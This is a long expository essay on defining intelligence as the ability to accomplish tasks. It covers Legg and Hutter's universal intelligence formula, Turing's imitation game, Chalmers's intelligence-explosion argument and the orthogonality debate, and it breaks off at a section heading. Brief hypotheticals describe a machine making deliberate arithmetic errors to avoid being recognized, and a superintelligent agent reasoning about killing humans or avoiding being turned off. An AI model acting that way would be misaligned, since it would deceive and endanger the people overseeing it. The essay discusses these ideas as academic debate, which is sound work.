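# Intelligence as the ability to accomplish tasks, and the problem of context

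## What the definition says and the terms it uses

Intelligence has no standard definition, but one family of definitions is common in artificial intelligence (AI) research. Their shared idea, the task-based definition, is that an agent is intelligent to the degree that it can accomplish tasks, or achieve goals, in an environment. The definition does not specify what the agent is made of or what, if anything, goes on in its mind. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave the field its name, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012) that we relate intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. Disputes over the definition mostly concern how much an agent's success depends on its circumstances, and whether a scale of degrees needs a point at which intelligence begins.

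### Agents, environments, tasks

An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a dog or a taxi driver. The environment is what the agent observes and acts on. For the taxi driver, it includes the streets, the traffic lights, the other cars and the passenger. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, gives the example of a driverless taxi. The car observes the road network through cameras and other sensors and acts by moving through it, while the passenger sets the task by naming a destination. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, allow an environment to be anything from a large, complex world to a game of tic-tac-toe.

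A task is an environment together with a rule for scoring what happens in it. "Drive to the station" becomes a task once someone decides how to score it, perhaps by the minutes taken or by whether the car arrives before the train leaves. Molina mentions travel time, safety, comfort, fuel and tolls as criteria for a driverless car, and a route that scores well on time may score badly on tolls. A goal is an outcome that an agent pursues. The passenger's goal, for example, is to catch the 8:15 train.

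Performance is the score an agent gets on a task, and ability is the score it is able to get. A driver who knows the city well but has a fever may take forty minutes to make a twenty-minute trip. Her performance that day is poor, but few people would conclude that she has lost the ability to make the trip in twenty. Tests record performance, and someone has to infer ability from it.

The Two Coins Game, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), shows how the terms relate. In each round, two 50-cent coins spin, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The payout is the score, which Legg and Hutter call the reward. With fair coins, one head turns up half the time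 and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no strategy does better. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads turn up 81% of the time and one head only 18%, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 18 cents a round. A player who keeps count of the results will notice the pattern and switch to guessing "two".

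Success on a single occasion is a poor guide to ability, as an example from Legg and Hutter shows. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is answering "yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed, judging by its experience, so they assess intelligence by expected success.

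### Three wordings

McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a page of questions and answers for lay readers, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical advantages such as height, which helps a person get things down from high shelves. McCarthy admitted that the definition was incomplete, because nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures we want to call intelligent. He thought that intelligence came in varying kinds and degrees, in people, many animals and some machines, and he rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a given machine is intelligent. He called a program "somewhat intelligent" if it performs impressively on a task that needs only mechanisms we already understand well.

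Legg and Hutter's wording is probably the best known: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It drops the narrowing word and requires breadth. In their example, if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at his level, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. On McCarthy's wording, one could simply call Deep Blue intelligent about chess, but on Legg and Hutter's, excellence at one game adds very little to an agent's intelligence.

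Other versions of the definition specify cognitive tasks. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, a report on the risks of advanced AI, gave Legg's definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. When a reader pointed out that Legg had not written this, Ngo explained that he had slightly rephrased the definition for people without a background in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. He noted that in Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent's body belongs to the environment, and the agent only sends it instructions. A reader who misses this will think a physically stronger agent counts as more intelligent. Adding "cognitive" prevents this mistake, much as "computational part" does in McCarthy's definition. With either wording, somebody has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, and part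 of what we credit to the agent depends on that decision.

### Tasks from outside and goals of one's own

"Accomplish tasks" and "achieve goals" often mean the same thing, but they differ when the agent does not care about the task. Linch, the forum commenter who corrected Ngo, imagined a child working through Raven's Progressive Matrices with no particular interest in the test. Each puzzle shows a sequence of shapes, and the child picks the shape that continues the pattern. If she gets the answers right, she has shown that she can do a cognitive task well, even though doing it served no goal of hers.

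Suppose she gets more bored. She could solve the puzzles, but she wants to be outside, so she ticks boxes at random and leaves for the playground. She has done badly by the tester's scoring rule but very well by her own goal. We can't learn much from either result about whether she can continue a pattern of shapes.

Ngo answered Linch that Legg and Hutter's environments already include the goal, in the rule that assigns reward, so each environment amounts to a task. This is right about their framework, but the framework assumes that the agent pursues the reward, and the bored child does not. If we score her on her behaviour alone, she gets the same score as a child who cannot do the puzzles. Legg and Hutter did consider an agent with no desire to use its intelligence, and set it aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That seems too hasty in the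 child's case, because she may show her ability within minutes if she is offered a sticker for each right answer.

Legg and Hutter wrote in 2006 that the most accurate framework would contain an agent, an environment and a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent based on it. They made the goal system part of the environment because that was sufficient for their purposes. They also kept it outside the agent's control, because an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever and accomplish nothing.

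An agent's own goals can also be hard to identify, and it may not have any. For example, it is unclear whether a thermostat is trying to keep the house warm. Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, raised this question about McCarthy's definition in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton's answer, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system has a goal when an observer understands it better by its outcomes than by its mechanism. The person living in the house does best to think of the thermostat as wanting 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does best to think about its parts. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends partly on who is observing it. A tester who sets a task avoids this problem by writing down the scoring rule, but sometimes measures an agent on something that is not one of its goals.

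### The collection of seventy definitions

Legg and Hutter did not simply announce their wording. They gathered some seventy definitions and looked for what recurred (Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*). Eighteen come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. Three features kept turning up:

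- Intelligence is a property that an individual agent has as it interacts with its environment.
- It has to do with the agent's ability to succeed, or profit, with respect to some goal.
- It depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments.

Put together, these give the "wide range of environments" sentence.

The features are common in the list but far from universal. The psychologist Lewis Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", mentions neither a goal nor an environment. N. E. Haggerty's only lists faculties, from sensation to reasoning, and Edwin Boring defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter's own definition is also in the list, among the eighteen from AI researchers. They argue in *Universal Intelligence* that abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning allow an agent to succeed across many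 environments, so a definition in terms of success already covers them. This is a fair way to connect the entries, but it assumes that the other abilities are for achieving success. Pei Wang instead defines intelligence by adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and even *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to him that largely accepts his approach, suggests giving task success only a slightly larger role.

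Several psychologists in the collection included context in their definitions. Anne Anastasi defines intelligence as the abilities that people need to survive and advance "within a particular culture". Howard Gardner defines it as the ability to solve problems or create products that some cultural setting values, and Robert Sternberg as the ability to get what you want from life within your "sociocultural context". Legg and Hutter point out that culture is part of the agent's environment, but Anastasi refers to one particular culture, while they require a wide range of environments.

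### What a definition can be for

How much any of this counts against the task-based definition depends on the definition's purpose. A definition can describe how people use a word, in which case it is wrong if they use the word differently. It can also give a word a particular meaning because that meaning will be useful.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of "explication", which replaces a loose everyday concept with one that is fit for science. For example, "fish" once covered roughly everything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals, but zoologists now use a narrower concept that excludes mammals. Carnap held that we should ask how satisfactory such a replacement is, and that it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. By his four criteria, the new concept should resemble the old one and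 be exact, fruitful (it helps us state general laws) and simple. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact but does not resemble the everyday concept of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions reports how the word is used, and says it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively the correct one. *Universal Intelligence* then fixes a sense and gives a formula for it, which sums an agent's expected success over all computable environments. If a critic found a high-scoring machine that ordinary speakers would refuse to call intelligent, this would be a much smaller problem for an explication than for a report of usage, because Carnap allowed explications to differ considerably from everyday use. Vagueness is a worse problem for an explication. Chen warns that a definition is imprecise if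 it relies on words like "broad" and "complex", which readers can interpret as they please, and "wide range" has the same weakness until someone specifies the range.

Defining intelligence is also different from testing for it. Legg and Hutter draw an analogy with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passed a certain set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Likewise, a machine built from special-purpose programs for standard IQ questions might earn a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else. Legg and Hutter would rather define the concept cleanly and accept that every practical test will fall short of it.

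### A parcel-sorting robot

A hypothetical robot sorts parcels in a brightly lit warehouse and puts 95% of them in the right bin. Its owner moves it, with its software unchanged, to a dimmer warehouse with the same belts, bins and kinds of parcel, where it gets 40% right. The robot is the agent, and the belts, bins, parcels and lamps make up its environment. The scoring rule in both warehouses is the share of parcels that end up in the right bin. The two percentages measure performance, but the definition is about ability.

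One objection to this definition is that it makes intelligence relative to context. Context means everything outside the agent that affects its success, such as lighting, tools, other agents, culture or test conditions. The robot appears good at its task in the bright warehouse and poor at it in the dim one, although nothing inside it has changed. If so, the question "How intelligent is this robot?" is incomplete unless we specify the warehouse.

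The other objection is that the definition has no threshold, meaning a level of ability above which something counts as intelligent. A robot that sorts 95% of parcels correctly does better than one that sorts 40%, which in turn may do better than a machine that drops parcels into bins at random, but we can't decide which of the three are intelligent from the definition alone.

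## What the definition settles in arguments about AI

The owner of the parcel-sorting robot needs to know how many parcels it will put in the right bin, and in which warehouse, but not whether it is intelligent. People who defend the task-based definition think the same is true of many arguments about AI. Once we know what a system can do and under what conditions, it makes little practical difference whether we call it intelligent.

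The definition is useful in arguments about AI because it applies to any kind of agent. Legg and Hutter thought the lack of an agreed concept of intelligence was most troublesome for artificial systems that differ greatly from humans. If a definition lists human faculties, we have to guess whether a machine with no body or childhood has them, but we can always give the machine a task and score it. Two people who disagree about the machine's inner life can still agree on the score. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether machines think to asking whether submarines swim, and a navy can measure a submarine's speed and range without deciding whether it swims.

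*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an e-book on AI, describes a panel where the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent because it was just a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, lost patience and asked whether that would still hold for a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and enclosed a star to capture its energy. Lanier could consistently have said yes, but then his use of "intelligent" would not help us predict what the program might do next.

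### Turing's replacement

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. He argued that if we took the meaning of "think" from common usage, we would have to settle the original question with an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

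Typing separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so the machine is not penalized for failing to look or sound human. McCarthy later used the word "computational" to make the same separation. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The player in his sample takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing probably intended the error, since he says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being recognized as a machine.

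Turing expected people to object that the imitation game ignores consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, if we take this view to its extreme, we can know that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. In ordinary life, we don't hold each other to this standard, but follow what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

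We sometimes ask people questions to check whether they understand something or have merely memorised it. Turing imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that it would, but that nobody wants to be compared to one. If the machine could keep answering like this, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance, a phrase that better fits a machine playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He granted that there was some mystery about consciousness but did not think we had to solve it before answering his question.

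The imitation game has a weakness that Turing admitted. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something we ought to call thinking that looks nothing like what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that we need not worry about it if a machine does play the game well. That is reasonable, but it means that failure in the game is evidence of very little, even though success is evidence of ability. The task-based definition avoids the problem by treating imitation as one task among many, so a chess program that cannot hold a conversation fails the imitation game but still scores well at chess.

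Turing also made two predictions for the end of the century. One was that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine. The other was that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Either prediction could have come true without the other, because the first is about what machines can do and the second is about how people talk. Turing considered the original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

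### Replacing the word

*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* turns the same idea into a general method. When people find that they mean different things by "intelligence", they should stop using the word and say what they mean. The method is named after a party game in which players must describe, say, baseball without using "bat", "hit" or "pitch". For example, Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says yes because he means vibrations in the air, and Barry says no because he means the experience of hearing. Each would accept the other's claim if it were put in those words.

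Suppose a law firm uses a language model to check contracts. A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Dana, a partner, says the system is not intelligent because it only predicts text. Omar, her colleague, says it must be intelligent because last week it spotted a missing liability clause that two lawyers had overlooked. If neither may say "intelligent", they can no longer argue about whether the system deserves the word. Omar's claim becomes that the system finds missing clauses, which Dana does not deny, and Omar already knows that it predicts text.

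Dana may also have meant that the system would fail on contracts unlike those in the text it learned from. The firm can test that forecast. It could draft fifty contracts under a statute passed last month, remove a necessary clause from half of them and see which ones the system flags. If the system catches 24 of the 25 gaps and rarely flags a complete contract, Dana was wrong about contracts of this kind. If it catches only three, she was right, and the firm should keep its lawyers on that work.

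Saying that a system "only predicts text" doesn't establish a limit on what it can do, though the word "only" suggests one. To predict the last line of a worked calculation reliably, a system has to get the calculation right, and to predict what a careful lawyer would write at the end of a review, it has to find the issues the lawyer would find. How a system works can still be good evidence about untested cases. If the firm learned that the program looked up its answers in a stored table, it would have no reason to trust the program with a contract that wasn't in the table.

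Dana may instead have meant that nobody is there to understand the contract. The philosopher Tim Crane takes a view like this in Alex Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that having a mind requires a single point of view on the world, and that a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once lacks one. The definition doesn't settle whether he is right. That doesn't matter to a firm that wants its contracts checked, but it leaves the definition no use to someone who wants to know whether the system could be wronged.

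Replacing the word "intelligence" with a definition can also expose a fault in the definition. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* points out that if Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, she would be far more able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, yet few people would say she had become more intelligent. The chapter therefore divides an agent's power to achieve its goals by the resources it uses, and defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from bees, which build hives but not dams, and beavers, which build dams but not hives.

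Dividing by resources removes the credit for Gates's money but may penalize her too much for having it. If the gift multiplies her resources by a hundred thousand and she spends it all to achieve ten times as much as before, her ratio falls to a ten-thousandth of what it was. This could happen without any change in her reasoning, since most people would struggle to spend ten billion dollars as carefully as they spend ten thousand. To get a stable figure, we would have to compare agents with the same resources, which means specifying part of the context.

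### Saying what the goals are

Replacing "intelligent" with "able to achieve its goals" helps only if we can say what the goals are. Sutton's answer, as with the thermostat, was that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to describe it as having one. He took the idea from Dennett, who had been working on it since *Intentional Systems* (1971).

Describing something as having a goal has to be useful, so not everything counts as having one. We could say that a stone wants to lie still and achieves its goal perfectly, but this wouldn't help us predict anything about the stone that we couldn't predict from its weight. If someone playing against a chess program assumes that it wants to win, though, she can predict that it will take an undefended queen, even if she has never seen its code.

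She will also keep this description if the program loses, because its moves still make most sense as attempts to win. A measure of intelligence has to distinguish what a system aims at from what it achieves. If we took a system's goals to be whatever it brought about, every system would achieve all of its goals.

Language models are a harder case than chess programs. Omar does best to treat the firm's system as trying to find gaps in contracts. A novelist who asks the same model for a villain's speech does best to treat it as trying to sound cruel. An engineer who wants to know why it garbles long numbers may do best to ignore goals and look at how it splits up digits. On Sutton's view, all three can be right. There may be no single answer to what the model is trying to do, and two observers with different but useful descriptions could give the same behaviour different scores. Omar avoids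 this problem by asking for a list of missing clauses.

The question of what goals a system has is harder to avoid when people worry that it will pursue a goal nobody gave it. Even then, people who disagree can each predict what the system will do without instructions, and compare their predictions with what happens.

### Chalmers's substitution

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" seems to need a general notion of intelligence more than any other argument about AI. Good, a statistician, argued that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a more intelligent one, which could design a better one still. If there is no such thing as intelligence, or no way to compare it between people and machines, it is hard to see what would be increasing.

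In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined what this argument requires. Some philosophers, including John Searle and Ned Block, hold that a machine could behave exactly as we do and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the dispute aside by stipulating that, for this argument, intelligence consists wholly of behaviour and dispositions to behave. He reasons that if machines produce outputs that seem superintelligent, they will transform the world whether or not they are truly intelligent.

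He then drops intelligence altogether and replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, and H is any capacity that we care about and that rises with G. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some particular kind of reasoning ability.

Suppose we can put a number on G for any system. Let G′ be the highest G of any system that a given system could create. G amplifies itself, starting from us, on two conditions. First, we must be able to build something with a higher G than our own. Second, among the machines that descend from us, if one system's G is some number of times higher than another's, its G′ must be at least that many times higher than the other's G′.

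The explosion then follows by arithmetic. Suppose our first machine has 1.1 times our programming ability. By the second condition, the best machine it can build is at least 1.1 times as able as the best we could have built, which is at least as able as the first machine. The second machine can therefore have 1.21 times our ability, the third 1.331 times, and the forty-ninth more than a hundred times. For H, Chalmers requires much less, only that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. Then H will explode too, unless something prevents the machines from using their abilities, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop.

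This version doesn't mention intelligence, so nobody can refute it by showing that intelligence is a confused idea. But the word had hidden an assumption that Chalmers makes explicit, which is that one general ability lies behind all the others. If so, a machine that gets better at programming will also get better at science, diplomacy and everything else. If not, we have to ask separately whether each ability would improve, and Chalmers admits that the answers are not obvious. He finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise with G than that the capacity to be happy would.

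The second condition on G is strong. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then to 2.5%, and so on. Machines would keep improving forever, but they would never get more than about 21% beyond where they started. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the explosion lack support, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the reasons for doubt.

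The argument also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the original argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. The same must be true of programming ability, which has no natural unit. The claim that one machine is 1.1 times as good a programmer as another means nothing until someone chooses a scale.

### One word in two premises

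In Chalmers's case the argument survived without the word. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that another well-known argument works only because the word changes its meaning halfway through. They reconstruct the argument that AI could cause human extinction from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
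2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis. If both premises are true, we might one day face a machine that we cannot control and whose goals are incompatible with our survival. In the standard example, the machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole world, including people, into them.

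Müller and Cannon say that for the first premise we imagine an agent like us but cleverer. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. For the second premise, Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly instrumental reasoning, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon read Legg and Hutter's definition the same way. So does *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which gives the name "instrumentality thesis" to the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

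Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to think there were better things to do, and a machine that surpassed us in every domain should be able to reach the same conclusion.

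If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Chess programs are already far better than people at finding the means to win, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argue that a machine that can widen its view this far should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. Those who fear AI suppose that a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but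 apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon can find no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A thought can be "accessible" to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the machine can come to believe it. A superintelligent Go player could consider any moral claim that we can, but it might not come to believe it, because greater intelligence makes some propositions harder to believe, such as "the moon is made of green cheese". If the machine's only goal is to win, "better" for it means "more likely to win", and it will judge that killing everyone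 is no worse than sparing them when its chances of winning are equal.

Häggström also explains why the machine would rarely change its goal after thinking about it. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. A machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips would decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to. It would switch only in unusual circumstances, such as when a more powerful machine offers to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it switches and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find if it doesn't.

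I don't think this is a weakness in his reply, since people can also be good at things they don't care about. The bored child could do the puzzles but didn't care about them. A machine might likewise write a better essay on ethics than any philosopher, and so succeed at ethics as a task, while caring only about Go.

The example of the general also supports Häggström's position more than Müller and Cannon's. She reconsiders which battles matter in order to win the war, and she can be a skilled general without taking the further step of asking whether the war is worth winning.

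Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent who knows them must act on them. A superintelligent machine would then give up its goal of making paperclips, unless morality favoured that goal. He doubts that all three claims are true, and philosophers dispute each of them, but he concedes that his case for stable goals partly assumes that they are not all true. He concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Leonard Dung concedes less in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He argues that people who tie moral reasoning to intelligence misconstrue the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, and that the appeal to objective morality also rests on a misunderstanding.

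*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends the opposite view. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In evolved organisms, what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so values are part of its intelligence from the start. This explains well why animals have the combinations of abilities and goals they do. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations are possible, and evolution may have produced only a few of them.

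Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their argument makes less practical difference than it might seem. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they say the risk of extinction is worth investigating because they may be wrong.

### Dropping the word

Crane would go further than replacing the word in particular disputes. He told Arnold that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, because the concept is evaluative, like "moral" or "rational". People who think unintelligently are still thinking. When we call someone's thinking intelligent, we mean that it is good in some way, and what makes it good varies. We call a person emotionally intelligent for understanding how other people feel and handling them well, even if she is hopeless at logic, and Crane says that this judgement depends heavily on context.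 In his view, psychologists who reserve the word for what IQ tests measure have stipulated a narrow meaning without discovering anything about what intelligence is.

He concludes that no single scale could rank people, animals and machines by intelligence. He also concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence, and that there will be no singularity (another name for the intelligence explosion), because the idea rests on an ill-defined concept. He does think there is a real question about what cognitive capacities humans have.

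Defenders of the task-based definition can accept much of this. A score is an evaluation, and the definition doesn't require intelligence to have a hidden nature. Legg and Hutter also stipulated a meaning, though theirs is much broader than what an IQ test measures. Crane's interest in particular capacities fits the taboo method, and Dana and Omar could settle their disagreement about contracts in his terms without losing anything.

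But Crane's conclusion about the singularity does not follow. Sixteen years before the interview, Chalmers had already restated the argument in terms of particular capacities. The vagueness of "intelligence" is not an objection to that version. To resist it, Crane would have to argue that no capacity amplifies itself in the required way, or that the capacities we care about would not rise with one that did.

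His conclusion about superintelligence is also too quick. By Bostrom's definition, a machine is superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and we can check this one domain at a time. If a machine were far better than any person at proving theorems, diagnosing illness, drafting laws and calming quarrels, we could say so without a scale that also ranked bacteria. Somebody would still have to choose the domains, but if the machine were ahead in all of them, their relative weights wouldn't matter.

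Crane disagrees with Legg and Hutter about mixed cases, where, for example, one machine is better at proving theorems and another is better at calming quarrels. Crane would only report both facts. Legg and Hutter want a single number for each machine, so they have to decide how much each task counts.

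## Averaging over all environments to remove the dependence on context

Legg and Hutter decide how much each task counts by including every task that a computer could simulate and weighting them all by one rule. If this works, nobody has to say which warehouse the parcel-sorting robot is in. The bright warehouse and the dim one both go into the calculation, along with chess, the Two Coins Game and infinitely many other environments, and the robot gets a single score that stays the same when its owner moves it. They call this score universal intelligence:

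Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) measures how complicated the environment is. To get the agent's score, Υ, we multiply its expected reward in each environment by the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> and add up the results.

### The agent, the environments and the reward

In the formula, an agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a rule of the same form, which gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The two take turns. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can go left, right, up or down, and the environment returns "cold" and a reward of 0, "warm" and a reward of 1, or "hot" and a reward of 0.3. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts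 as an agent, and so would an impossibly large table of prepared answers.

When we add up rewards, which agent does better can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round. Another spends its first 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2 a round, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. They draw level after 640 rounds, and from then on the explorer is ahead.

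Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by discounting, multiplying each reward by a fixed fraction for every round of delay. With a fraction of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. An agent that discounts like this hardly plans more than twenty rounds ahead, and whatever fraction we choose, some tasks require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter therefore do without a discount and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. The choice between patience and haste remains, but it now depends on how much weight each environment gets, because some environments give most of their reward early and others late.

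The sum covers every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. Tossing a coin qualifies, because a program can calculate the odds even though it can't predict the tosses. Without this restriction, some environments would have no finite description, and most would have too little structure for any agent to learn from. Legg and Hutter think the restriction is minor, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

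### Why simple environments weigh more

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. For a long string of random digits, there is usually no program much shorter than the string itself. The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it, so we have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language.

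Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights, however small, would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places, and it gives 58 for the fifth. We think 10 is the intelligent answer because "add two each time" is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must also choose between many explanations of what it has seen. When simple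 environments have more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations does better on average.

A complicated environment can still be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine a world full of intricate patterns in which every action brings the maximum reward. A program for that world would be very long, but an agent that does nothing would succeed there. The weights depend only on the length of an environment's description, not on how hard it is to do well there.

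The formula ranks simple agents roughly as we would want. Deep Blue scores lower than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. An agent that plans scores higher still. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward each turn, climbing brings none, and sliding down brings sixteen times the resting reward. The basic learner mostly stays at the bottom, while an agent that looks two turns ahead will climb. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, which uses the weights 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

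Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To be sure of finding the shortest program for an environment, we would have to run all the shorter candidates and see whether any gave the same result. Some would run forever, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by testing the agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts running time.

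### Two agents in three environments

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments, a coin game, a maze and a card game, and two agents, A and B. On reference machine X, the shortest programs for the environments are one, two and three bits long, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On machine Y, the card game has the one-bit program and the coin game has the three-bit program. (Real programs would be much longer.)

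| Environment | Weight on X | Weight on Y | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Card game | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On machine X, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so A is more intelligent. On machine Y, A scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.65, so B is much more intelligent. The agents and environments are the same in both cases.

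Programming languages often differ in this way. Calculating an average takes one word in a language made for statistics but several lines in a language with few built-in commands. If the designer of machine Y built in a command for dealing and comparing cards, the program for the card game would be short.

### How far a reference machine can change the ranking

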